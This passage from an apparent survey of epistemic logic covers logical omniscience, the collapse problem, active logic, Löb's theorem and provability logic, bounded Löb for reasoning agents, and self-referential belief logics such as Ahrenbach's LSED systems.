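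Kubono and Tojo change which worlds count as possible for her. If two worlds differ only in propositions that she is unaware of, she can't tell them apart. She therefore can't distinguish the actual world from one in which the missing intermediate result is false. From that second world, she can't rule out a third in which the angle is not 30 degrees. She explicitly knows something only if it is true at every world she can reach by combining these two kinds of step, so she does not explicitly know the answer, although the first student does. In the new logic, explicit knowledge still requires implicit knowledge and awareness, but the two together no longer guarantee it.

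None of this helps when an agent is short of time. Kubono and Tojo set aside the case of a chess player who knows the rules but misses a checkmate because there are too many lines of play to search. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis had already complained in *Reasoning Situated in Time I* (1990) that Fagin and Halpern don't make clear how a sentence comes to be absent from the awareness set. The explanation is obvious enough when the agent lacks the vocabulary, but when a long proof uses only familiar terms, the modeller has to decide by hand which theorems the agent has noticed.

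### Why easy steps add up

A natural compromise is to let the agent believe all the easy consequences of its beliefs and only some of the hard ones. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, argue that no agent can be like this. They call a consequence *trivial* if the agent can derive it within n applications of its rules, where n is at least 1 and depends on the agent's abilities. Suppose that an agent believes every trivial consequence of its beliefs, and let q be a sentence with a very long proof from premises that the agent believes:

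1. The first line after the premises follows from them by one application of a rule. It is a trivial consequence, so the agent believes it.
2. The second line follows by one application from sentences that the agent now believes, so the agent believes it too.
3. The same holds for every later line, including the last, which is q.

If Goldbach's conjecture follows from the Peano axioms, an agent that believes the axioms and every trivial consequence of its beliefs also believes the conjecture. Reducing n, the number of steps a trivial consequence may take, doesn't avoid this, because the argument uses only single steps. Any agent therefore either believes everything its rules can derive from its beliefs or fails to believe some trivial consequence of them.

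This *collapse problem* affects some of the earlier models more than others. By definition, Konolige's agents apply their rules until nothing new follows, so the collapse applies to them, and they avoid omniscience only because their rules are weak. The third condition on a closure function has the same effect. Consider an agent that believes exactly what it can derive from its stored sentences in at most four steps. If it stores one of its more distant conclusions, further sentences come within four steps. A second round of inference therefore adds beliefs, so no closure function describes this agent. The agent also violates Kaplan and Schubert's first constraint, because telling it something it already believes can change its beliefs.

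Konolige saw the difficulty and suggested labelling beliefs with their depth. A predicate D(k) would mark a sentence as k steps from the base, and modus ponens would apply only while the total stayed below a limit. Kaplan and Schubert object that the agent's beliefs would then include standalone sentences such as D(5), which have no meaning in the scheme. They also note that the labelled rule is unsound on any ordinary reading of D, although Konolige's agents are supposed to reason soundly.

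### What an agent believes and what it can infer

Bjerring and Skipper respond to the collapse by treating inference as a change of belief state. An agent that believes p and p → q may not yet believe q, but asking it whether q is true prompts it to make the inference, and it can then answer yes. The agent counts as competent if it can draw the trivial conclusion, whether or not it has already done so.

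Bjerring and Skipper's formal model uses *impossible worlds*, at which any incomplete or inconsistent set of sentences may be true. It keeps Hintikka's clause for belief, but the accessible worlds may now include one where p and p → q are true and q is not. This change alone is too permissive, because an agent could then believe p without believing, or being able to infer, anything that follows from it. Requiring impossible worlds to obey some weaker logic is too restrictive, because it makes the agent omniscient in that logic. Bjerring and Skipper mention a computer that generates classical proofs. It reasons classically but runs out of time, so describing it as a perfect reasoner in a different logic misrepresents its limits.

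They therefore leave impossible worlds unrestricted and add an operator ⟨n⟩, meaning "after some n steps of reasoning". An impossible world w′ is an *n-expansion* of w if everything true at w is true at w′, and everything true at w′ can be derived from the truths at w in at most n applications of the rules. A possible world's only expansion is itself, since it is already closed under consequence. Replacing each accessible world with one of its n-expansions gives a belief state the agent could reach. The formula ⟨n⟩Bq is true if the agent believes q in at least one such state.

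Axiom K, which made belief closed under known implication, is replaced by a weaker principle: if q follows from p₁, …, pₖ within n steps, and the agent believes all of p₁, …, pₖ, then ⟨n⟩Bq. Steps add up across premises. If the agent can reach p in one step and p → q in two, it can reach q in 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps, the last of which is modus ponens. If the rules are complete for propositional logic, then as n grows without limit, ⟨n⟩Bq becomes true of exactly the sentences that an omniscient agent with the same starting beliefs would believe.

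Ågotnes (2004), in *A Logic of Finite Syntactic Epistemic States*, had already separated the two ideas in a different formalism. His agents store a finite set of sentences and explicitly know only those. His logic replaces closure under modus ponens with a statement about the future. If an agent knows p and p → q, and has a mechanism for deducing q from them, it "will know q in the future if he chooses to". He argues that using modus ponens once is the same kind of thing as using it a million times, since each use takes some work. Kaplan and Schubert would reply that this makes ordinary talk about belief nonsensical, because nobody who accepts both premises has to find out that Fido is a dog. They are probably right about people, but for a program with a list of sentences in memory, Ågotnes's boundary between what is known and what can be deduced is easier to locate, and it does not move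 when somebody installs a faster prover.

Mark Jago drew another lesson from the collapse. Any agent that is not omniscient must miss some trivial consequence of its beliefs, and Jago finds such oversights bizarre. He proposes that it is always indeterminate which oversights an agent has made, so nobody can rationally accuse it of a particular one. If Bjerring and Skipper are right, oversights need not be indeterminate, because an agent that has not yet drawn a trivial conclusion can still draw it as soon as it matters.

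Their own account overstates what an agent can deduce, because ⟨n⟩Bq requires only that some chain of n steps leads to q and ignores the search for that chain. For example, a short calculation can confirm the factors of a large number even if they took years to find. An agent may therefore be a few steps from a conclusion and still be unable to give the answer when asked. The model also counts every step as equal. *Steps out of Logical Omniscience* (Solaki 2017) extends the approach with a quantitative version that tracks the resources reasoning consumes.

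A more recent system, presented in *Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026), tracks the resources needed to obtain evidence. In this system, F_a φ means that resource a is enough to obtain evidence for φ. A resource may be an amount of time, a battery charge or a security clearance, provided that there is a way to combine two resources and a way to choose between them. In one example, a robot explores a graph and learns something at each point it visits, and the resource an exploration requires is the total length of the paths. A resource that is enough to obtain a piece of evidence is also enough to obtain anything weaker, and combining two pieces of evidence requires the combination of their resources.

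This budget covers gathering evidence but not drawing inferences from it. If evidence for p costs 1, evidence for p → q costs 2, and costs combine by addition, then a budget of 3 is enough for q. Bjerring and Skipper's agent needed 4 in the parallel case because it also had to perform the inference. Majer and colleagues allow evidence for a tautology to have a high cost, and mention hard mathematical proofs. But they attach costs to sets of worlds, and all logical truths hold at the same worlds, so a deep theorem of pure logic has the same cost as "p or not p". Their system is therefore better suited to modelling the cost of sensor readings or database access than the cost of proofs.

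### Theorems with dates

All these models either leave out the time that reasoning takes or include it but give the agent no way to refer to it. In 1990, Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis objected that logicians usually study only the "final tray" of conclusions, the set of everything that an agent would ever prove. They illustrated the problem with the example of Dudley, who must save Nell from an approaching train. Every second he spends planning leaves him one second less to act, so he needs to reason about how long his own reasoning is taking.

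Their alternative is *step-logic*, which they and others later developed into *active logic*. The agent begins with no beliefs at step 0. At each later step it receives any new observations and draws every conclusion that follows from the previous step's beliefs by a single application of its rules. Its belief set is always finite. The agent also carries forward some earlier beliefs, but it must drop others, such as Now(i), the belief that the current step is i, which has to disappear at step i + 1. As Elgot-Drapkin, Kraus and colleagues write in *Active Logics*, the current beliefs are in general only a subset of everything proved so far.

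Smullyan's Bₙp, "the reasoner believes p on day n", also carried a date. In the more advanced step-logics, the agent's own language contains dated statements of this kind, so the agent can believe K(i, φ), meaning that it knew φ at step i, and use this as a premise. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis distinguish the agent's theory, which may be inconsistent, from a second theory that describes the agent from outside and should be consistent. For their simplest step-logic, they showed that the outside theory determines whether the agent believes any given sentence at any given step.

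Dates also affect negative introspection. Suppose an agent assumes φ is false whenever it does not know φ. To list at step i everything it does not know at step i, it would need infinitely many new beliefs, and adding them would change the set it was describing. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis let self-knowledge lag by one step, so the agent concludes ¬φ at step i if it did not know φ at step i − 1. A program can check the finite list of beliefs from the previous step, so the computability obstacle to complete negative introspection does not arise.

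### A contradiction four steps away

To see how these models differ, suppose that the robot in Blocks World stores five sentences about the striped block:

- w: it is on the white block.
- s → h: if it is steel, it is heavy.
- h → u: if it is heavy, the robot cannot lift it.
- u → f: if the robot cannot lift it, it is on the floor.
- f → ¬w: if it is on the floor, it is not on the white block.

A software update now adds s, the sentence that the striped block is steel. The robot's only rule of logic is modus ponens, so the shortest derivation from s to a contradiction with w has four steps.

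With classical deductive closure, the robot would believe every sentence as soon as it stored s. In Konolige's model, it would immediately believe h, u, f and ¬w alongside w, and nothing further would happen. Kaplan and Schubert's example machine would accept s after checking that it did not already believe ¬s. Since its ASK function never combines clauses, the machine would not find the conflict unless another program worked out ¬w and told it, in which case it would discard w.

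We give the active-logic robot an additional rule for handling contradictions. If a sentence and its negation are both present at one step, the robot records the contradiction at the next step and carries neither sentence forward. The table compares this robot with one in Bjerring and Skipper's model that happens to make the same inferences.

| Step | Active logic | Impossible-worlds model |
|---|---|---|
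| 0 | Believes the five old sentences and s | Same beliefs; ⟨4⟩B¬w is already true |
| 1 | Adds h | Can add h; if it does, ⟨3⟩B¬w |
| 2 | Adds u | Can add u; if it does, ⟨2⟩B¬w |
| 3 | Adds f | Can add f; if it does, ⟨1⟩B¬w |
| 4 | Adds ¬w, and so believes both w and ¬w | Can add ¬w; if it does, it believes both |
| 5 | Records the clash and loses w; derives ¬w again | Still believes both |

The active-logic robot must draw each conclusion on schedule, whereas the other robot can but need not. If the other robot spends its steps on something else or does nothing, ¬w remains four steps away. At step 3, both robots believe that the striped block is on the floor and also that it is on the white block. This puts them in some danger, because if somebody asks for the striped block, they have two places to look and no sign that anything is wrong.

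The impossible-worlds robot can't remove the contradiction by reasoning, because an expansion only adds sentences. Bjerring and Skipper leave open what should happen next. If we gave their robot the full classical rules, it could infer any sentence. With modus ponens alone, it keeps both contradictory beliefs.

At step 5 the active-logic robot drops both w and ¬w, but it immediately derives ¬w again from f and f → ¬w, which were both present at step 4. Since w has no such support, it does not return. The rule therefore favours a derived sentence over a bare observation. This fixes an outdated belief if the update was correct, but if the update was faulty, the robot discards a true observation and keeps the error.

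Deleting s at this point would not be enough, because the robot has been carrying h, u and f forward as separate beliefs, which would remain and keep producing ¬w. The robot would also have to trace h, u and f back to s, remove them, and then restore w. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues treat these lingering causes and consequences of contradictions as a problem in its own right.

Logic doesn't settle whether to blame s or w, either. The robot needs to know how reliable its updates are, how recently it looked at the striped block, and whether steel blocks of that size are too heavy for it. For this reason, Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis argue against handing contradictions to a separate module while the main reasoner waits. In active logic, the record of the contradiction is itself a belief, so the robot can reason from it while taking another look at the block.

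## Löb's theorem and belief in one's own reliability

The robot with contradictory beliefs about the striped block needed to know which of its sources to trust. One of those sources is its own prover. It would be natural for an agent to believe that whatever it proves is true, which means believing □φ → φ for every sentence φ. Löb's theorem severely limits this. It applies to Peano arithmetic, and to any stronger theory T whose provability predicate meets the three conditions of Hilbert, Bernays and Löb:

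If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates how odd this is with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If T proved "If the hypothesis is provable, then it is true", it would also prove the hypothesis, and T would be unsound if the hypothesis is false. Yet the conditional looks like something one could accept without knowing whether the hypothesis is true.

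### The proof

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts that the theorem answers a question Leon Henkin posed in 1952. Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked about a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, so that T proves H ↔ □H. H could be provable and true or unprovable and false, and neither possibility looks absurd. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T proves H, because T proves □H → H.

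His proof uses a different fixed point. By the diagonal lemma, for any φ there is a sentence ψ that is provably equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". Every line below is a theorem of T, given the assumption on line 7.

| Line | Theorem of T | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | First condition, applied to the left-to-right half of line 1 |
| 3 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | Line 2 and the second condition |
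| 4 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | Line 3 and the second condition again |
| 5 | □ψ → □□ψ | Third condition |
| 6 | □ψ → □φ | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □φ → φ | Assumption |
| 8 | □ψ → φ | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | ψ | Line 8 and the right-to-left half of line 1 |
| 10 | □ψ | First condition, applied to line 9 |
| 11 | φ | Lines 8 and 10 |

The first six lines hold for any φ, true or false. They show that a proof of ψ would yield a proof of φ. Together with the assumption, this gives line 8, which is what ψ was constructed to mean, so T has proved ψ and can use it.

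*The Unprovability of Consistency* compares this with Curry's paradox, which appears to prove that Santa Claus exists. Take the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", and suppose that it is true. Then its "if" part holds, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists, which is what the sentence says. The sentence is therefore true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof replaces truth with provability and leads to no paradox, because line 7 usually fails. If T could define truth for its own language, the counterpart of line 7 would hold for every φ, and T would prove everything. A consistent T therefore cannot do this, so the agent cannot state "everything I prove is true" as one sentence of arithmetic and has to state the claim separately for each φ.

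### A self-fulfilling belief

Smullyan retells the proof in *Forever Undecided* as a story about a reasoner of type 4 who hopes for a cure. His doctor, whom he trusts, tells him that the cure will work if he believes that it will. This doesn't yet give him a reason to believe it. He then visits the island of knights and knaves. To match ψ exactly, suppose that a native tells him, "If you ever believe that I am a knight, then the cure will work." The reasoner thinks as follows:

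1. Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. Then I will believe what he said, and I will also believe that I believe he is a knight. So I will believe that the cure will work.
2. According to my doctor, it will then work. So if I ever believe that the native is a knight, the cure will work.
3. That is just what he said, so he is a knight.
4. Now I believe that he is a knight, so the cure will work.

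The doctor's promise corresponds to □φ → φ and the native's remark to ψ. If the doctor was right, the reasoner's new belief is true, but the argument would have convinced him just as well if the doctor had been wrong.

This reasoner depended on a native making the right statement. Smullyan calls a reasoner *reflexive* if, for every q, there is some p for which it believes p ↔ (Bp → q). By the diagonal lemma, every theory that contains arithmetic is reflexive. He calls a reasoner *modest* if it believes Bp → p only for those p that it believes. In these terms, Löb's theorem is that every reflexive reasoner of type 4 is modest.

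### What the agent can and cannot prove

Gödel's second theorem also follows from Löb's theorem, without the sentence G, when φ is ⊥. The consistency statement ¬□⊥ is logically equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, so if T proves this statement, T also proves ⊥.

The agent may still be reliable, since T may be sound and a stronger theory may prove that it is. T also proves Prf(n, ⌜φ⌝) → φ for each number n separately. If n codes a proof of φ, T proves φ by that proof, and if not, T refutes Prf(n, ⌜φ⌝). But □φ → φ covers all numbers at once, and T cannot combine these infinitely many cases in a single proof unless it already proves φ. The agent can therefore trust a particular proof it has found, but it cannot prove in advance that any proof of φ it might find would be right. This also makes it hard for an agent to approve a successor that will act on proofs nobody has seen yet.

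*The Unprovability of Consistency* quotes a 1951 lecture in which Gödel concluded that nobody can consistently claim both that he perceives all the axioms of a well-defined system to be correct and that they contain all of mathematics. Anyone who perceives that the axioms are correct also perceives that they are consistent, which the axioms do not imply. Similarly, if a modelled agent is certain that its arithmetic is sound, its belief set contains more than the theorems of that arithmetic, and the modeller must also represent the extra belief.

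Consistency alone gives little assurance about what an agent believes about itself. A faulty rewrite might add to Peano arithmetic the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The result is consistent, because Peano arithmetic cannot refute the new axiom. Yet every proof in the old theory is also a proof in the new one, so the new theory proves its own inconsistency. A search for a contradiction would never find one, and for each number n, the theory proves that n does not code a proof of ⊥, while also proving that some number does. In *Forever Undecided*, Smullyan compares such theories to a cheque marked "payable at some bank" in a universe with infinitely many banks, all of which refuse it, though no finite number of refusals proves that the cheque is bad.

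Smullyan calls a reasoner *stable* if it believes p whenever it believes Bp. The theory with the faulty axiom is unstable, because it proves that it proves ⊥, but it does not prove ⊥. Sound theories of arithmetic are stable, because if they prove that φ has a proof, φ has one.

### The logic of provability

Which general principles can an arithmetical agent prove about its own proofs? Gödel noted in 1933 that one can treat provability as a modal operator, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but he did so in connection with a system, now called S4, that includes Axiom T. The right system for provability in a single theory is *GL*, which logicians named after Gödel and Löb. It has the tautologies, modus ponens, necessitation, axiom K and one more axiom:

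□(□φ → φ) → □φ

This is Löb's theorem as a statement inside the theory. To see that T proves it, call the whole formula S. The second and third conditions are enough for T to prove □S → S, so T proves S by Löb's theorem. Axiom 4 follows from the other axioms of GL.

In 1976, Robert Solovay proved that if T proves every arithmetical instance of a modal formula, then GL proves the formula. GL is therefore the complete propositional logic of what a sound agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic can prove in general about its own provability. An observer who knows that the agent is sound can correctly assert more than GL proves, including □φ → φ for every φ. Adding this schema, known as axiom T, makes GL inconsistent, and adding axiom 5 makes it prove □⊥, so several standard logics of belief and knowledge do not fit such an agent.

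GL makes it easy to calculate what the agent concludes about itself. Substituting ⊥ for φ in the axiom gives □¬□⊥ → □⊥, so the agent believes that if it can prove its own consistency, it is inconsistent. Similarly, let N be a sentence provably equivalent to "the negation of N is provable". By GL, a sound T proves N ↔ □⊥. Since T can neither prove nor refute □⊥, it can neither prove nor refute N.

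Smullyan's reasoner of *type G* is the corresponding idealised believer. It is of type 4 and also believes in its own modesty, which means that it believes B(Bp → p) → Bp for every p. It really is modest, whether or not it is reflexive:

1. Suppose that it believes Bp → p. Because it is normal, it believes B(Bp → p).
2. From this and its belief in its own modesty, it concludes Bp.
3. From Bp and Bp → p, it concludes p.

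A consistent type G reasoner can't believe in its own consistency, since that would amount to believing B⊥ → ⊥. If it is also stable, it can't believe in its own inconsistency either, because it would then believe B⊥ and hence ⊥. Smullyan describes such a reasoner as "doomed to eternal uncertainty on this issue". It can still be completely confident in every theorem it has proved.

One objection is that GL describes symbol manipulation rather than belief. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a forum post, argues that a purely syntactic logic is a poor model of an agent embedded in the world it reasons about, and that correcting the model removes the basis for the difficulties. Real beliefs do have meanings that a list of theorems leaves out, but the eleven-line proof uses only the three conditions and the fixed point, so it applies whether or not the symbols have meaning. A richer model of belief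 avoids the conclusion only if its beliefs violate one of the conditions or lack the fixed point, and the modeller must specify which.

### Agents with a proof limit

Perhaps Löb's theorem does not apply to real agents, because they cannot search through proofs of every length. Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof in T of at most k characters. For any fixed k, this argument is correct, because T can check all of the finitely many texts of at most k characters. If one of them proves φ, then T proves φ. If none does, T proves ¬□ₖφ. In either case, T proves □ₖφ → φ. This holds for every φ, so T also proves that no contradiction has a proof of at most k characters.

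These proofs are useful to the agent only if it can find them within its own limit, which it cannot always do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a program that does the opposite of what it can prove about itself. In simpler terms, the program searches for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it will print "no". It prints "yes" if it finds one and "no" otherwise. If T is sound, there is no such proof, because the program would find it and print "yes", making the proved statement false. So the search fails and the program prints "no". T can prove this by checking the failed search, but the proof needs more than k symbols.

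The length of proof needed to certify a limited form of consistency is only partly known. A proof that no contradiction has a proof of at most n symbols must have at least n^ε symbols, for some positive constant ε. Duclaux and colleagues credit this bound to Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák, and describe it as an open question whether about n symbols are enough. If they are, an agent could certify the consistency of nearly all the proofs within its reach.

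An agent that expects to expand its memory would rather have one proof that covers every limit. This is where Löb's theorem returns. Critch measures proofs in characters, since a proof of three lines can still be too long for any computer if one of the lines is long enough. He assumes that T can represent every computable function, can write the number k in about log k characters, and can use abbreviations. The three conditions then acquire costs:

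| Condition | With no limit on length | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| First | If T proves φ, it proves □φ | If T proves φ in k characters, it proves □ₖφ |
| Second | Proofs of φ → ψ and φ yield a proof of ψ | Proofs of a and b characters yield one of a + b + c, where c is constant |
| Third | If φ has a proof, T proves that it has one | If φ has a proof of k characters, T proves □ₖφ in E(k) characters |

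Here E is the *proof expansion function*, which gives the cost of verifying a proof from inside the theory. Now let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows faster than E does when applied to any multiple of log k. Critch's theorem has this form:

*If T proves that, for every k, p(k) is true whenever it has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then there is a threshold beyond which T proves p(k) for all k.*

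The proof follows Löb's, but also tracks the length of each step. Choose g(k) to grow faster than log k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) is well below f(k). Let ψ(k) be equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".

1. Suppose that ψ(k) has such a proof. Verifying it inside T takes at most E(g(k)) characters. Combining the proof with its verification gives a proof of p(k), which is shorter than f(k) once k is large.
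2. By the assumption, p(k) is then true. This establishes ψ(k) for all large k, by one general proof of fixed length.
3. To apply the general proof to a particular k, T only has to write k down, which takes about log k characters. For k = 10¹⁰⁰ that is 333 binary digits. The result is shorter than g(k), so ψ(k) does have a proof of the required length, and p(k) follows.

If p does not mention k and f(k) is k, this is Löb's original theorem. The new cases concern agents whose behaviour depends on their limit. Suppose we program a robot to put the striped block on the floor if and only if it finds a proof, of at most k characters, that it will do so. For all sufficiently large k, the robot finds a proof and puts the block down, even though nothing seems to get the process started. This is because T can prove from the program that such a proof would make its own conclusion true, as the doctor's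 promise did. Critch developed the theorem for programs that read each other's code and cooperate if they can prove that the other will. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) calls this setting open-source game theory.

The theorem's reach depends on E. Critch estimates that E is roughly linear for practical theorem provers, since checking each step mostly means comparing strings. Duclaux and colleagues proved a bound for Peano arithmetic with two added constants, showing that verifying a proof of ℓ symbols inside this theory takes at most a polynomial in ℓ, of degree 16. A polynomial suffices because the argument only requires verifying proofs whose length is a power of log k, and any fixed power of log k is smaller than k once k is large enough. They checked the result in Lean, a system for verifying formal proofs, and this bound took up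 about 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines. Language models wrote most of the code, but Lean's kernel checks every theorem, so readers have to trust the definitions rather than the models.

The polynomial bound removes an assumption but gives a weaker guarantee for agents of realistic size. Both versions state that a threshold exists, but not how large it is. With a bound of degree 16, the argument works only if (log₂ k)¹⁶ is smaller than k. Even ignoring all constants, this holds permanently only once k exceeds 10³², and no machine could store a proof that long. Verification may require far less than the proved bound, and if Critch's linear estimate is right, this particular obstacle disappears. Until someone calculates the constants, an agent with a fixed limit of, say, a billion characters may be above or below the threshold.

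## Belief logics that allow self-reference

GL has no axiom that an agent's beliefs are true, or even that they are consistent. Most people who model knowledge and belief want such axioms. Their systems are consistent only because they cannot express "I do not know this sentence". If an agent's theory includes arithmetic and refers to its own sentences by numerical codes, the diagonal lemma guarantees that such sentences exist.

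### The usual logics with fixed points added

Three systems are especially common. *S5*, the most popular logic of knowledge, has axioms K, T and 5. *S4*, which Hintikka chose because he rejected negative introspection, has K, T and 4. *KD45*, the usual logic of belief, has K, D, 4 and 5. All three include necessitation. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) shows that they all become inconsistent if, for every φ, the language has a sentence ψ that is provably equivalent to "if I know ψ, then φ" or "if I believe ψ, then φ".

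Apart from this fixed point, the proof of Löb's theorem needs only axiom K, axiom 4 and necessitation. S4 and KD45 include axiom 4, and S5 proves it:

1. If φ is true, the agent does not know ¬φ, by axiom T. By axiom 5, it knows that it does not know ¬φ. So φ → K¬K¬φ.
2. Putting Kφ in place of φ gives Kφ → K¬K¬Kφ.
3. Axiom 5 also implies ¬K¬Kφ → Kφ. By necessitation and axiom K, K¬K¬Kφ → KKφ.
4. Steps 2 and 3 give Kφ → KKφ.

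Löb's theorem therefore holds in all three systems. In S4 and S5, Kφ → φ is an axiom for every φ, so every φ becomes a theorem. KD45 has no truth axiom, but its axiom D implies B⊥ → ⊥ (the agent does not believe a contradiction), so ⊥ becomes a theorem. Ahrenbach finds the same fault in a system by Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann that combines knowledge and belief.

Defenders of these logics can reply that the logics were never meant to express self-reference. Ahrenbach answers that people understand sentences like "If I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2", and that an advanced artificial agent would too. He adds that logicians already put fixed points into these systems when they define φ to be common knowledge if φ is true and everybody knows that φ is common knowledge.

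The second of these points is weak. In the definition of common knowledge, the defined sentence never occurs under a negation, and equations of that kind have a solution in every possible-worlds model. Adding common knowledge to S5 therefore cannot make it inconsistent. In L ↔ ¬KL, however, L occurs under a negation, and the equation has no solution in any model that satisfies axiom T. Arithmetic is the stronger reason to worry, because it supplies both kinds of fixed point if knowledge is a predicate of coded sentences.

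### Operators and predicates

Richard Montague showed in 1963 that a knowledge predicate can lead to contradiction under assumptions much weaker than S5. Suppose a theory contains arithmetic and its predicate K satisfies the truth axiom and necessitation. The diagonal lemma then gives a sentence L equivalent to ¬KL, where KL abbreviates "the sentence with L's code is known".

| Line | Theorem | Reason |
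|---|---|---|
| 1 | KL → L | Truth axiom |
| 2 | KL → ¬KL | Line 1 and the fixed point |
| 3 | ¬KL | Line 2 |
| 4 | L | Line 3 and the fixed point |
| 5 | KL | Necessitation, applied to line 4 |

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. The argument uses no introspection, and it does not even use axiom K.

Richmond Thomason later proved a companion result for belief, which, unlike knowledge, need not be true. If an agent believes arithmetic and all logically valid sentences, its beliefs satisfy axioms K and 4, and it believes Bφ → φ for every φ, then it believes every sentence.

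These results persuaded many researchers to treat knowledge and belief as operators rather than predicates. *Languages with Self Reference II* argues that this only hides the problem. Perlis points out that a reasoner must be able to think "I have a false belief", which is a statement about sentences in general. It must also understand remarks about wording, such as "If you had said 'John' instead of 'Mr Smith', I would have known who you meant". He therefore added a substitution device to modal logic, which brought the contradictions back.

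In one of his theorems, Sub(P, Q, A) is an operator that asserts the result of putting Q for every occurrence of A in P except the last. Let N be the formula ¬Sub(P, P, P). Then Sub(N, N, P) asserts the result of replacing the first two occurrences of P in N with N, which is ¬Sub(N, N, P). So Sub(N, N, P) is equivalent to its own negation. This is a version of the liar paradox, which any device that asserts the results of arbitrary substitutions will produce. The derivation uses no axiom about knowledge, so it does not count against operators for knowledge in particular.

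Perlis's other theorem is more damaging. This time the substitution device relies on a restricted truth predicate, which is consistent when added to ordinary first-order logic. Adding it to S5 produces a contradiction, and the proof needs only axioms T and K and necessitation. The contradiction must therefore come from combining the restricted device with the principles about knowledge.

*A new modal liar* (Parent, 2016) derives a contradiction for operators without any substitution device. Parent defines q as the proposition that q is not necessary, and assumes that q and "q is not necessary" are necessarily equivalent. If axiom T holds at every world, q must be both true and false. Walter Dean had criticised Montague's use of the necessitation rule in 2014, and Parent's argument does not use that rule. Parent concludes that the standard systems with axiom T are paradoxical and that their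 consistency proofs are worth little.

That conclusion does not follow, because the argument proves only that no proposition in these models satisfies the definition of q, and standard modal logic does not assume that one does. Operators are safe as long as nobody adds the fixed point, but they are less general. After a bad software update, the robot in Blocks World might need to reason that some of the sentences it received are false, which requires quantifying over sentences, and an operator does not allow that.

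### Restricting the principles

A modeller can keep the predicate and apply principles such as Kφ → φ to only some sentences. The theory still proves L ↔ ¬KL by the diagonal lemma, but it no longer assumes KL → L. Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque proved that the predicate version is consistent if its axioms cover only sentences that translate formulas of modal logic.

Bolander develops a more general method. He represents sentences as points in a graph that records which sentences depend on which others for their truth, and uses properties of the graph to prove that theories for introspective agents are consistent. The truth of K On(striped, white) depends on On(striped, white), which depends on no other sentence. L depends on KL, which depends on L. The simplest restriction based on such a graph is to assume the principles only for sentences whose dependencies contain no loop.

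That would also exclude some useful sentences. Bolander's examples of introspection include "I believe that some of my beliefs are false". Its truth depends on all of the agent's beliefs, possibly including this one. He also observes that loops arise between agents. If Alice and Bob play a game, Alice tries to predict Bob's strategy, which depends on his prediction of hers. Each is then indirectly reasoning about their own reasoning, even if neither is trying to construct a paradox.

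Self-modification makes it harder to tell which sentences are safe. Suppose the robot stores its sentences in numbered slots, and one sentence is "I do not know the sentence in slot 7". If slot 7 contains On(striped, white), this sentence is ordinary and useful. If the robot reorganises its memory and moves the sentence into slot 7, it becomes equivalent to "I do not know this sentence", just like L, even though its symbols have not changed. A restriction based on the form of sentences must therefore exclude all sentences of this kind. Alternatively, the robot can recheck its dependencies after every change to its memory.

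### Giving up introspection

Ahrenbach prefers to drop introspection (axiom 4). He keeps self-reference because he regards it as indispensable for human-like agents, and he keeps axiom K and necessitation because they belong to every standard modal logic. He keeps the truth axiom because rejecting it would go "against the entire history of Western philosophical thought", and axiom D because a logic without it would only describe how people think, including their contradictions. He offers two "Löb-safe epistemic doxastic" logics, LSED-R and LSED-S.

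| Principle | Formula | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom K, for knowledge and belief | K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ), and the same with B | Both |
| Truth | Kφ → φ | Both |
| Belief consistency (axiom D) | Bφ → ¬B¬φ | Both |
| Knowledge entails belief | Kφ → Bφ | Both |
| Necessitation | From φ, infer Kφ | Both |
| Reasonable Belief | Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ | LSED-R |
| Supported Belief | Bφ → ¬K¬Kφ | LSED-S |

Reasonable Belief means that an agent never believes φ while believing that it does not know φ. Ahrenbach considered a stronger condition, Bφ → BKφ, under which the agent believes that all its beliefs are knowledge. He rejected it partly because a cautious agent should not believe that all its beliefs are knowledge, and partly because the condition restores positive introspection when combined with "knowledge entails belief". Negative introspection for belief would also restore positive introspection.

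Montague's argument is a natural test for these logics because it doesn't use introspection, and both logics fail it. K satisfies the truth axiom and necessitation, so if the language contains a sentence L equivalent to ¬KL, the same five lines derive a contradiction. The second version of Ahrenbach's paper, from August 2024, still has both principles and does not mention Montague's theorem.

He proves that his logics are Löb-safe, but his definition only requires each operator to lack one of the conditions for Löb's theorem or to allow inconsistent beliefs. His proof uses small possible-worlds models in which positive introspection and Löb's theorem fail. Those models contain no sentence like L, so a contradiction caused by L would not show up in them.

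Dropping the truth axiom would not rescue LSED-R either. Let β be a sentence equivalent to ¬Bβ, "I do not believe β":

1. Suppose that the agent believes β. Then it also believes the equivalent sentence ¬Bβ.
2. Knowledge entails belief, so ¬Bβ implies ¬Kβ. The agent therefore believes ¬Kβ.
3. By Reasonable Belief, an agent that believes β does not believe ¬Kβ. So the agent does not believe β.
4. This makes β a theorem. By necessitation the agent knows β, and so it believes β, which contradicts step 3.

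A parallel argument with L refutes LSED-S without the truth axiom. If the agent knows L, it knows ¬KL. But it then also believes L, so by Supported Belief it does not know ¬KL.

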